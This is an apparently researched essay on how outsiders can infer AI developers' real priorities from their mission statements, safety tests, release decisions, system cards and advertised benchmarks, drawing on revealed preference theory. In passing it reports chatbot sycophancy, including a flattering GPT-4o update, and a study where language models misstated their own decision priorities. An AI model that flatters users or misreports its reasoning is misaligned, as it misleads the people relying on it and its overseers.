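# Inferring what an AI developer values from its evaluations and release decisions

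## What does it mean to read a developer's values from its conduct?

OpenAI has said since 2018 that its mission is to make artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefit all of humanity. In 2019 it delayed publishing the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because its staff were unsure how the model would affect society. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), restated the mission and called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but credited it with leading OpenAI to its current practice of releasing models step by step and learning from their use.

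OpenAI's stated mission was the same when it held each position. Its leaders had either changed their minds about what the mission required or come to want something else as well, and nobody can tell which from the mission statement. Reading a developer's values from its conduct means inferring the priorities behind decisions like these.

Stated values are the goals a developer says it has in its mission, charter, policies and public remarks. Operative values are the priorities that best explain what the developer does when its goals conflict, such as when finishing a safety test would delay a launch. Outsiders cannot observe operative values directly, so they infer them from artifacts, which are anything a developer produces that outsiders can examine, such as a test result, a policy, a default setting or a launch.

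Saying that a developer's operative values put speed ahead of caution means that this ranking predicts its decisions better than the alternatives do. The claim doesn't assume that a company with thousands of employees has a single mind. Operative values need not be hidden or sinister, and they may match the developer's stated values exactly. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for a preference inferred from a choice among available options rather than from what the chooser says, but developers' choices often fail to meet the conditions economists attach to that inference.

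In *Theory in Practice* (1974), Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished between the espoused theory people give when asked how they would act and the theory-in-use that governs what they do. An observer has to infer the theory-in-use from behaviour, and the person may not know that the two differ. A gap between a developer's mission and its conduct therefore need not involve a lie. John Meyer and Brian Rowan made a similar argument about organisations in a 1977 paper, *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt the formal rules society expects because the rules bring legitimacy and resources, but keep daily work only loosely tied to those rules because following them closely would interfere with it. An AI developer that did this would produce safety paperwork that satisfies regulators but decide launches on other grounds. From outside, its paperwork can look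 much the same as paperwork that does constrain launches.

Abeba Birhane and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022). They read 100 highly cited conference papers line by line, noted the merits each paper claimed for its work, and found 59 values, with performance, generalisation and efficiency among the most common. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. Researchers are probably less guarded in a technical paper than executives are in a mission statement, but it is easy to praise a value in either. A launch or a default setting sometimes shows what a developer would give up for efficiency, which praise in a paper does not.

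### The missions and how they have changed

The OpenAI nonprofit has to describe its mission on a yearly return, and the US tax authority can use the description to judge whether the organisation still deserves its tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the wording on every return from 2016 to 2024. On OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The return for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025, has only the shorter mission from OpenAI's *About* page, to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim, in *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, pointed out that OpenAI dropped "safely" while it was turning from a nonprofit into a business increasingly focused on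 profit.

The missing "safely" is weaker evidence than it looks. Willison's comparison shows that OpenAI added the word to its returns only in 2022. The mission sentence appears without it in both the 2018 Charter, which sets out the principles behind the mission, and the 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI promised "safe and beneficial AGI" in the Charter's next sentence and still uses that phrase on its website. The phrase "safely benefits humanity" also still appears further down the 2024 return, in a passage about a safety committee. Someone tidying the form to match the website would have made the same deletion as someone who had stopped caring about safety. The loss of the clause about financial return is stronger evidence, because it goes with a change in the company's structure. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, governs a public benefit corporation, which has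 a public purpose written into its legal form but can also earn money for shareholders.

A similar caution applies to the principles that Altman published in April 2026. Euronews (2026) compared them with the 2018 Charter and found less emphasis on AGI, noting that the Charter explicitly mentions building AGI safely and beneficially. Altman does call for safe systems, though under the heading of "resilience". Such documents rarely mention trade-offs, but he writes that OpenAI may at times have to give up some "empowerment" of users for more resilience, without saying how much.

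Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives Anthropic's mission as making sure that "the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its *Making AI systems you can rely on* gives its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The same page calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions". An arbiter matters only when goals conflict, so this is a claim about operative values, and outsiders can compare it with the company's record. Anthropic defends building a technology that it considers dangerous as "a calculated bet", on the grounds that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. This makes the comparison harder, because someone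 who accepts the bet can defend almost any competitive launch as serving the mission.

Google DeepMind's mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", according to *Finding humour in AI*, a page on its site. The lab combines the original DeepMind with Google Brain, whose systems, according to Google DeepMind, help Google rank search results and serve advertisements. Because the lab belongs to a larger company with its own products and mission, the parent company may influence a launch more than the lab does.

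Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, replaced the mission in its 2023 annual report, to "give people the power to build community and bring the world closer together", with a new one in its 2024 report, to "build the future of human connection and the technology that makes it possible". The new wording also appears on Meta's *Company info* page. By the middle of 2026, Meta (2026) was describing that future in a results announcement as "powered by artificial intelligence and immersive technologies". The annual reports also provide evidence of Meta's conduct, including that advertising brings in substantially all of its revenue and that the apps that carry it accounted for 79% of costs and expenses in 2024.

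xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that makes the chatbot Grok, had a mission of three words on xAI's *Our Mission* page: "Understand the Universe". SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and the division now goes by SpaceXAI. On the newer page, SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe*, the old mission has become a title and the mission is to "build AI tools that assist researchers". The parent company has kept a version of the original. Fortune (2026) quoted the mission in SpaceX's prospectus, where "to understand the true nature of the universe" comes between making life multiplanetary and carrying consciousness to the stars. The company's legal form had changed well before any of this. According to Quartz, xAI began as a public benefit corporation and gave up that status by May 2024.

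Meta and xAI do not promise safe AI in their missions, so a careless launch would not contradict them, although Meta lists "keeping people safe and preventing harm" among its principles. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do make promises about safe AI, but in words broad enough to justify either withholding a model or releasing it. An outsider therefore has to look at the decisions a developer makes leading up to a launch to learn how it weighs its goals.

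### How a model reaches the public

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then trains it further on a reward signal, which is a score given to each answer the model produces. This training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from paid raters, a second model that imitates those raters, users clicking a thumbs-up, or an automatic check such as whether a program runs.

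The developer chooses what to score and how much each score counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is *w* × approval + (1 − *w*) × accuracy. A flattering answer gets 0.9 for approval and 0.4 for accuracy, and a frank one gets 0.6 and 0.8. The frank answer scores higher when *w* is 0.5, by 0.70 to 0.65, but the flattering one scores higher when *w* is 0.7, by 0.75 to 0.66. The switch comes at about 0.57. A model can therefore learn sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, because of a weight the developer chose without considering flattery.

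Developers rarely publish such weights. Outsiders see the model's behaviour and sometimes a text used in its training. Anthropic released Claude's full constitution for anyone to reuse, and Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reported that Claude uses it to write part of its own training data. OpenAI's 2024 tax return described a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches models the text of written safety specifications. A document used in training has at least some effect on the product, while a mission page may have none. The size of that effect depends on scores that the company doesn't publish.

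Next the developer evaluates the model by running structured tests of what it can do and how it behaves. The developer chooses which tests to run, who runs them, and what happens after a bad result. A bad result on a blocking evaluation can stop a launch, while a tracked evaluation is recorded and watched but can't stop a launch by itself. Some developers make some of these choices in advance in a safety framework, a set of written rules that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the developer promises to have in place. The rules have an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, then certain protections must be working before release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are two such frameworks.

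Outsiders see only the evaluation results a developer publishes and the external testers it names. OpenAI, for example, reported on its 2024 return that it had given specialists in misinformation, hateful content and bias early access to Sora, its video generator. A developer also chooses a few benchmarks, or standard tests, whose scores it highlights in the launch announcement. Outsiders can't tell a test that nobody ran from one whose result the developer kept to itself.

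A developer with a new model can release it to everyone, sell access to selected customers, publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model) so that anyone can run it, wait, or keep it in-house. It may also run an A/B test first, comparing the reactions of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. Outsiders see the date, the price and who gets access, but they seldom see the internal debate unless a leak, a lawsuit or the developer's own account reveals it. OpenAI gave such an account when it explained why it had launched a sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 despite some testers' misgivings. Outsiders may also know which bodies had a say. OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to oversee critical safety measures in development and deployment, but outsiders can't tell from the committee's existence how often it has changed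 a launch.

The developer of a released model must also decide what the product remembers about its users, whether their conversations are used in later training, and what the refusal policy is (the rules and training that determine which requests the model declines, and for whom). Each of these product settings has a default, which applies to users who change nothing. This step is the easiest for outsiders to inspect, since anyone with an account can look at the settings and try out requests. But their observations may soon be out of date or not apply to other users, because a developer can change a setting overnight or vary it by country and price.

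### Model cards and system cards

The last step is a document about the model, and the developer decides what goes into it and when it appears. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short standard document to accompany a trained model. It describes the model's intended uses, the data behind it, how well it performs for different groups of people and under different conditions, and any ethical considerations.

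A system card covers the product and safeguards around the model as well as the model itself. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare the model to an engine, which needs the rest of the car to go anywhere. They credit Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises from the interaction of data, model and product, not from the model alone. This matters for judging a developer's conduct because a model that readily gives dangerous instructions may be part of a product whose filters catch nearly all of them, and a card about the model alone would omit those filters.

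Developers use the terms "system card" and "model card" loosely. Sidhpurwala and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards for their most advanced models, with safety tests and outside evaluations. Meta had 22 system cards, which mostly explained to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. Google favoured model cards accompanied by separate safety documents, and Microsoft published "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose as a system card. Because there is no common format, a topic missing from one company's card may be covered in another of its documents, and comparing cards by title alone will mislead.

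In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) systematically studied what developers leave out of model cards. They drew 43 requirements from 26 guidelines on AI ethics and from other literature on documentation, then checked ten published model cards for them. All ten cards explained the model's data, training process or results, and six contained some assessment of risk. Overall, the developers focused on capability and reliability and neglected explainability, fairness and users' autonomy. This pattern may reflect their priorities, but the sample is small and comes from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where most developers are not the large companies discussed here. Puhlfürß and colleagues also suggest that the thin treatment of ethics may come from the original template, which introduced the subject as a vague item at the end and which developers may simply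 have filled in.

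## When does a choice show what a developer values?

Inferring a developer's values from its conduct means treating its choices as evidence of its preferences. Economists have argued since the 1930s about when that is justified, and most of the problems they found with inferring preferences from shoppers' choices also arise with AI developers' choices.

### Samuelson's consistency condition

Economists once explained purchases by assuming that shoppers maximise utility, an inner satisfaction that economists had no way to measure. As Beck recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), Paul Samuelson set out in 1938 to rebuild the theory of demand from observable choices alone. If someone buys basket A when they could have afforded basket B, the purchase reveals that they prefer A to B. Samuelson's consistency condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is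 that this person must never buy B when they can afford A.

The same reasoning applies to a lab dividing up its engineers' time. Suppose a safety test takes 2 weeks, a new feature takes 1, and the lab has 10 weeks. It runs three tests and builds four features, which takes all 10 weeks. One test and six features would have taken only 8, so the lab has revealed a preference for the plan with more testing. A year later, a test takes 1 week, a feature takes 2, and the lab has 13 weeks. It runs one test and builds six features, which takes all 13 weeks, although the three-test plan would have taken only 11. No single ranking of the two plans is consistent with both choices.

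Now suppose that in the second year a test takes 4 weeks, a feature still takes 1, and the lab has 10 weeks. One test and six features take 10 weeks, while the old plan would take 16. The lab has cut its testing by two-thirds, but this doesn't indicate that it cares less about safety, because it no longer has time for the old plan. An outsider who counted the tests without knowing how long each one took would see the same drop in both versions of the example.

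Later economists extended Samuelson's result. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger condition, which also rules out longer cycles such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, has the same implications for demand as the older theory based on rankings. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Economists now use such functions to predict what people will choose in situations not yet observed.

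Consistency is a weak requirement, however. A lab that launched every model on the day training ended would satisfy it, and so would a lab that never launched anything. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts from choices and uses a preference ordering only to represent them formally. The ordering doesn't include the reasons for those choices.

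### Commitment, habit and context

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen complained that his colleagues expected one preference ranking to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise their idea of what they should do and describe what they actually choose. He wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". The passage is from his 1977 essay *Rational Fools* and is reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006).

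According to *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005), Sen's argument depends on distinguishing three motives: self-interest, sympathy and commitment. People who act from sympathy feel better when someone else does better, so helping also serves their own welfare. People who act from commitment help because they think they should, even if they end up worse off. An outside observer would see the same delay whether a lab postponed a launch to protect its reputation, because its staff would be distressed if the model hurt someone, or because it had promised to.

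One reply is to define preference broadly enough to include all of these motives. The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats a preference as a total ranking that reflects every consideration the chooser finds relevant, including duty. On this definition, if a lab delays only because it promised to, it still prefers to delay. Operative values are rankings of this kind, so Sen's objection doesn't prevent an outsider from inferring them. But they are harder to use for prediction, because different motives can produce the same ranking. A lab that delays to protect its reputation may stop when nobody is watching, and one that delays because of a promise may stop when the promise lapses.

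Habitual choices are harder to interpret, because they may involve no comparison between options. A lab may run the same tests on each new model because it ran them on the last one. The list of tests then shows what somebody valued when they drew it up, perhaps years earlier. An outsider can learn more from the times the lab departed from its routine, since somebody probably had to decide to do that.

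Choices can also look inconsistent because their context differs. Sen's 1993 paper *Internal Consistency of Choice* describes a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two. The guest seems to prefer nothing to an apple in one case and the reverse in the other, but is only being polite. Similarly, a lab might refuse to release a dangerous capability first but be willing to release it second. An economist can remove the inconsistency by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different options. But if every option includes all of its circumstances, nobody ever faces the same choice twice and no behaviour can count as inconsistent.

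Beck discusses a similar case, in which someone drinks coffee on ordinary mornings but tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. An observer who saw this person only on ordinary mornings would infer that they always prefer coffee, and would wrongly predict coffee on the day of the meeting. Similarly, how a developer acted in years when it had no close rival is a poor guide to what it will do when it has one.

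### What the chooser believed

In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. His best-known objection is that a choice shows a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believed. Beck illustrates this with Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful would be bad at predicting what Sam eats next. A lab is in much the same position as Sam if it releases a harmful model after its tests wrongly found the model safe.

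*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) replies that economists can include beliefs in their descriptions of the options. Sam chose what Sam took to be avocado, and that choice does reveal a preference. Beck objects that people believe countless things about any option. To decide which beliefs belong in the description, an economist has to know which ones influence the chooser, and that is already information about the chooser's preferences. The dispute is about what "preference" should mean in economics. Hausman and Thoma agree that, in practice, economists need to know what the chooser believed about the options.

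Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose that launching a model would gain a lab 100 units of whatever it cares about. An optimistic lab puts the chance of serious harm at 0.1% and weighs that harm at 50,000 units. A ruthless lab puts the chance at 1% and weighs the same harm at 5,000. Each lab multiplies the chance by the weight to get its expected cost:

- Optimistic lab: 0.001 × 50,000 = 50
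- Ruthless lab: 0.01 × 5,000 = 50

Both labs expect a net gain of 50 units, so both launch. The optimistic lab cares ten times as much about the harm, but nobody could discover this from the launches.

A risk estimate that the lab recorded before deciding lets us separate how much weight it puts on a harm from how likely it thinks the harm is. If the gain is *G*, the chance of harm is *p* and the weight on the harm is *H*, a lab launches when *p* × *H* is less than *G*, or when *H* is less than *G*/*p*. Suppose the gain is 100 and the lab wrote down 1% and launched anyway. Then its weight on the harm is below 100/0.01, or 10,000. A lab that weighed the harm at 50,000 and believed the 1% figure would have calculated an expected harm of 500 and held the model back. If the lab wrote down 0.1% instead, we can conclude only that *H* is below 100,000, so we learn little about how much it cares.

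A decision to withhold a model sets a lower limit on how heavily a lab weighs the possible harm, while a launch sets an upper limit. If the gain from launching is 100 units each time, a lab that launches at an estimated risk of 0.5% and holds back at 2% must weigh the harm at between 5,000 and 20,000 units. A few decisions with recorded estimates can therefore narrow the range more than a long series of launches without them.

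The timing of the record matters because, after a launch, a lab can claim to have given a possible harm any weight it likes by reporting a low enough probability for it. An estimate written beforehand is better evidence, but staff who want to launch have a reason to understate the probability, and outsiders still have to guess how much the lab expected to gain. The best estimates come from people who did not stand to benefit from the launch and whose figures the decision-makers accepted.

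### Recovering the preferences of language models

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used the same step to study the preferences of language models rather than those of the companies that make them. They gave DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5 descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes, or one of two childhood conditions. They asked each model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate prompt, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

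Yamin and colleagues then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions. If *p* is the model's stated probability of illness, diagnosing illness has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Ruling it out has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of missing it, and deferring has a fixed cost. They assumed that a model chooses each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to minus its expected cost, so it usually, but not always, picks the option with the lowest expected cost. The decisions determine only the ratios between the costs, since the overall scale is arbitrary.

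Suppose a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm. Diagnosing and ruling out then have equal expected harm when the chance of illness is 20%, because 0.8 × 1 equals 0.2 × 4. A model that switches from ruling out to diagnosing at 20% is acting as if the ratio were four to one. If the probabilities weren't stated, a model that diagnosed illness very readily might be giving missed cases a lot of weight, or might be estimating that most of the patients were ill.

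Yamin and colleagues inferred costs from each model's ordinary decisions, and these costs matched between 61% and 82% of those decisions, depending on the model. When they asked each model what costs it would use in general, its answers matched only 24% to 58%. The comparison somewhat favours the inferred costs because the researchers had fitted them to the models' decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, which makes it easy to find costs that fit their decisions. The gap was widest for GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting (82% against 24%) and almost vanished for Llama when the researchers asked about costs in particular cases (61% against 60%).

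Adding a probability to the decision prompt changed the trade-offs implied by the model's decisions, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate. When shown that estimate, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting made decisions that fitted a single set of trade-offs every time. If people respond similarly, making a lab write down its risk estimate before a launch would reveal its priorities but might also change them.

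Language models do well on Samuelson's kind of test. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that several of them rarely chose in cycles when picking investment portfolios. But the models in the medical study often misreported their own priorities, so consistent choices don't guarantee accurate self-description. Researchers also have far fewer decisions from which to infer a developer's preferences, because they can test a model on as many cases as they like, while a developer makes only a few major launches a year, each in a different market.

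### Different goals or bad planning

The argument so far assumes that choosers are reasonably good at getting what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer without that assumption. They wrote about AI systems that learn people's goals by watching them, but the result applies to any observer.

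Armstrong and Mindermann described a person as a reward function *R*, which scores what the person might do in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those scores into behaviour, with all of the person's skill, bias and error. The observed behaviour π is the planner's output, so *p*(*R*) = π. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because one can always pick a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. So even someone who could predict a person's every action would not know the person's goals from the actions alone.

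Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't work here. Several absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do and plans it perfectly. A believable explanation of someone's goals and biases needs far more detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for wine and for chocolate. Preferring simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations. It also can't distinguish the believable explanation from one in which the person has the opposite goals and pursues them in exactly the wrong way.

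Their example of opposite goals is a poker game. Alice has a strong hand that only four tens could beat, and Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. Her call fits both explanations, even though she wants to win in the first and lose in the second.

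A lab that launches a model after a hurried safety test may have wanted speed and planned well, or wanted safety and planned badly. To choose between these explanations, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions.

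We might reasonably assume that an AI developer reads its own test results, prefers more revenue to less, and won't keep making a mistake that is easy to fix once others have pointed it out. The last assumption is especially useful because one hurried test could easily be bad planning, but a fifth, after public complaints about the first four, probably isn't. These mild assumptions exclude nearly all of the strange planners that the theorem allows. The remaining disagreements are mostly about the company's competence, which outsiders can investigate.

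Armstrong and Mindermann also note that one could settle the question about Alice by looking at her decision procedure, to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. For a company, the nearest equivalent is its internal memos and minutes. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that the parts of the procedure have to mean what their names suggest, which applies to companies too. A file called "risk assessment" may record how the company decided, or somebody may have written it to justify a decision already made.

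### Does a company have preferences?

Samuelson's shopper was a single person, but a launch may involve researchers, lawyers, salespeople, investors and a chief executive who disagree. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a company as a coalition whose members bargain over its goals. The bargaining seldom produces a consistent ranking of those goals, so companies attend to different goals at different times and let departments pursue their own.

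A lab that worked like this might adopt strict safety rules in the spring, when its policy staff had the chief executive's attention, and break them in the autumn, when a rival's launch had alarmed the sales team. It would fail Samuelson's test even though nobody had lied or changed their mind. Because no single preference would lie behind both decisions, an outsider could learn only which group tends to win when the groups disagree, and that could change with the next reorganisation.

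Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can nevertheless be an agent in its own right, if its organisation allows it to form consistent beliefs and goals and act on them. They also showed why this takes more than counting votes. Suppose three executives agree that they should launch a model only if the tests were adequate and the likely harm is small:

| | Were the tests adequate? | Is the likely harm small? | Launch? |
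|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Head of research | Yes | No | No |
| Head of safety | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the executives think the tests were adequate and most think the harm is small, but most also oppose the launch. If they vote on the launch itself, the company holds the model back. If they vote separately on the tests and the harm and follow the results, the company launches it. Their opinions are the same in both cases, so the outcome reflects the company's procedure as well as what the executives want.

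A company could still have operative values, which need only predict what it decides. A company with stable leadership and a fixed procedure for approving launches may be more predictable than most individuals. If a company is in a power struggle, an outsider may do better to predict what each faction will do.

### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

Some people avoid the question of whose preferences count by looking only at results. Their slogan, "the purpose of a system is what it does", comes from the British management consultant Stafford Beer, who argued that there was no point in claiming that a system's purpose was to do what it constantly fails to do. *Systems* (2024), an essay defending the slogan, recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are exactly what it was designed to produce. Applied to AI, this would mean that a developer whose chatbot flatters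 its users intended it to do so.

The blogger Scott Alexander criticized the slogan in April 2025. He argued that a hospital that cures two-thirds of its cancer patients is trying to cure all of them, and that New York's buses don't run in order to emit carbon dioxide. *The Purpose of the System Is What it Does* (2025) quotes his complaint that people use the slogan only for far-fetched accusations, such as the claim that police who solve few crimes must exist to tolerate crime.

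Many readers defended Beer, and Alexander answered them in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025). The most popular defence was the weaker claim that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider whether it is succeeding at some other purpose. Alexander agreed, but said the slogan leaves no other possibility, when the task may be hard or different groups may have conflicting aims.

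Alexander also proposed judging a claim about purpose by what it predicts. If someone offered the hospital a cheap way to cure more patients, the hospital would eventually adopt it. If its cure rate were rising, nobody there would try to lower it to two-thirds. Only "cure as many as possible" predicts this behavior; "cure two-thirds" does not. This is also the right standard for operative values, and it explains why an average result is poor evidence of them and why an outsider learns more from how a developer responds when someone shows it how to do better.

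One reader, Leah Libresco Sargeant, suggested asking whether the system would happily switch to an option that had the good effect without the bad one. Alexander liked the test but doubted that it always has an answer. He imagined a charity that could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive. The board, the junior staff and the donors would switch, but the chief executive would refuse. Cyert and March would have called this charity a coalition of people with different goals.

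The test has another limitation for AI developers. A lab would probably remove its chatbot's flattery if the chatbot would stay just as popular, which suggests that the lab doesn't value flattery for its own sake. But the lab's operative values depend on how much popularity it would give up to remove the flattery, and the test doesn't show this.

Another defender argued that anyone who keeps a system running, knowing its results, has accepted those results. This is true in the limited sense that the people in charge must have preferred the system to the alternatives they thought they had. How much that preference shows about their values depends on what the alternatives were, as it did for the lab that ran fewer tests when each one took longer.

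### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an action can distinguish between people whose qualities others can't observe. Suppose a degree raises a worker's pay by 10 units, and earning it takes effort equivalent to 6 units of pay for an able worker and 14 for a less able one. Only able workers will earn the degree, so employers can use it to identify them, even if the course teaches nothing useful. The degree works as a signal because less able workers need more effort to earn it. If it took everyone effort equivalent to 9 units, both kinds of worker would earn it, and employers couldn't use it to tell them apart.

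The same logic applies to withholding a model. Suppose the earlier launch is worth 100 units and two labs both put the chance of harm at 1%. If one lab weighs the harm at 50,000 units, its expected harm from launching is 500, so it is 400 units better off withholding the model. If the other weighs the harm at 5,000, its expected harm is 50, so withholding would leave it 50 units worse off. Only the more cautious lab withholds the model, so outsiders can tell the two apart. But if praise for withholding were worth 60 units, both labs would withhold and outsiders could no longer distinguish them by this choice.

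A likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence separates two hypotheses. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio to give the odds afterward. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a lab is safety-first, meaning it would put avoiding serious harm ahead of launching early. The probabilities in the table are invented.

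| Evidence | Probability if safety-first | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | New belief that the lab is safety-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a mission statement about safety | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Withholds a model with no outside pressure | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% |
| Withholds a model under outside pressure | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.67 | 63% |

The mission statement may be true, but it barely changes the observer's belief, because nearly every lab would publish one. Ten independent statements of this kind would raise the belief to 63%, but a lab that has published one page of principles will easily produce nine more, so the statements aren't independent.

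Withholding a model is much stronger evidence because labs that aren't safety-first do it only 5% of the time in this example, while a safety-first lab does it 30% of the time. Pressure from a regulator or a threatened lawsuit raises those probabilities to 30% and 50%, so withholding a model under pressure is weaker evidence. In real cases, outsiders often can't tell how much pressure there was. If pressure is equally likely to be present or absent for both kinds of lab, the probabilities average 17.5% and 40%, and the observer's belief that the lab is safety-first rises to 70%.

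An ordinary launch is also evidence, but it is weaker because even a cautious lab would have released most of the models that get launched. Without outside pressure, a safety-first lab launches with probability 0.70 and another lab with probability 0.95, so a launch lowers the observer's belief that the lab is safety-first from 50% to 42%.

The result also depends on the observer's starting estimate. Someone who gave the lab only a 10% chance of being safety-first would move to 40% after an unforced decision to withhold a model, and could reasonably remain doubtful. Someone who started at 90% would move to 98%. The two could still agree that the decision was six times as probable from a safety-first lab as from one that isn't. If they disagreed about that figure, they could investigate, for example, how often labs with a poor safety record have withheld a model without outside pressure.

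## What do the benchmarks a developer advertises show?

A launch announcement has room for only some of the scores a developer could report. A developer gives up almost nothing by printing one score instead of another, so by the logic of costly signals the choice is weak evidence of what it values. But every large developer makes this choice in public several times a year, and outsiders can collect and compare these choices.

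### What developers highlighted in 2025

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The researchers chose developers that ranked well on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and that Stanford's AI Index listed as makers of notable models. Seven are American or European, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and four are Chinese. The researchers recorded every benchmark in each announcement by hand. They found 231 different benchmarks, and 27 of the announcements had none.

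Developers describe the same test in different ways, so Baack and colleagues sorted the tests into 22 categories according to what each test's creators said it measured. One researcher assigned the categories and the others reviewed them. The team left out model cards and technical papers because they wanted to know how developers advertise to the general public. Their data cover only 2025, so they can't show whether that year was typical.

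Developers mostly highlighted different tests. Of the benchmarks they highlighted, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements and comes from a mathematics competition for American school students. Ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks test mathematics at least in part, and three test coding. Over the year, developers highlighted mathematics, coding and general reasoning less often. They more often highlighted agent tasks, in which the model has to plan a series of steps or use software tools to reach a goal. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks were new in 2025.

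*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) treats a benchmark that several developers highlight as more serious evidence of what models can do. The auditors took some benchmarks from papers at a research conference, and from five recent release reports they kept only those that appeared in at least two. Widely reported benchmarks are less useful for inferring a developer's values. If nearly every lab reports a mathematics score, reporting it has a likelihood ratio close to one and is weak evidence of what any particular lab values. An unusual choice is stronger evidence, provided that the lab had a reason for it other than a good result.

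Companies also write more of the tests than they used to. Of the people who wrote the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues collected, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. For the tests published in 2025 that Western developers highlighted, the industry share was 64.5%. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. Building a test lets a company decide what counts as a good answer. It also takes money and staff time, so it is better evidence of what the company wants to measure than reporting scores on somebody else's test.

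Almost three-quarters of the announcements included at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Two of these, MMMU and MMLU-Pro, were created to track progress toward AI that matches the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. Baack and colleagues argue that developers who highlight such tests imply that their models are getting closer to AGI and to replacing human workers. That message fits the part of OpenAI's mission about building AGI, but has no bearing on the part about benefiting everyone. However, the argument relies on the purpose for which the tests were created, and a developer may report MMLU-Pro only because its rivals do.

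### The missing safety tests

Baack and colleagues write that "not a single benchmark" in their data addressed bias, potential harms or safety. None of the 11 developers highlighted a test of how its model portrays race and gender, for instance, or of whether instructions hidden in a web page can take control of the model.

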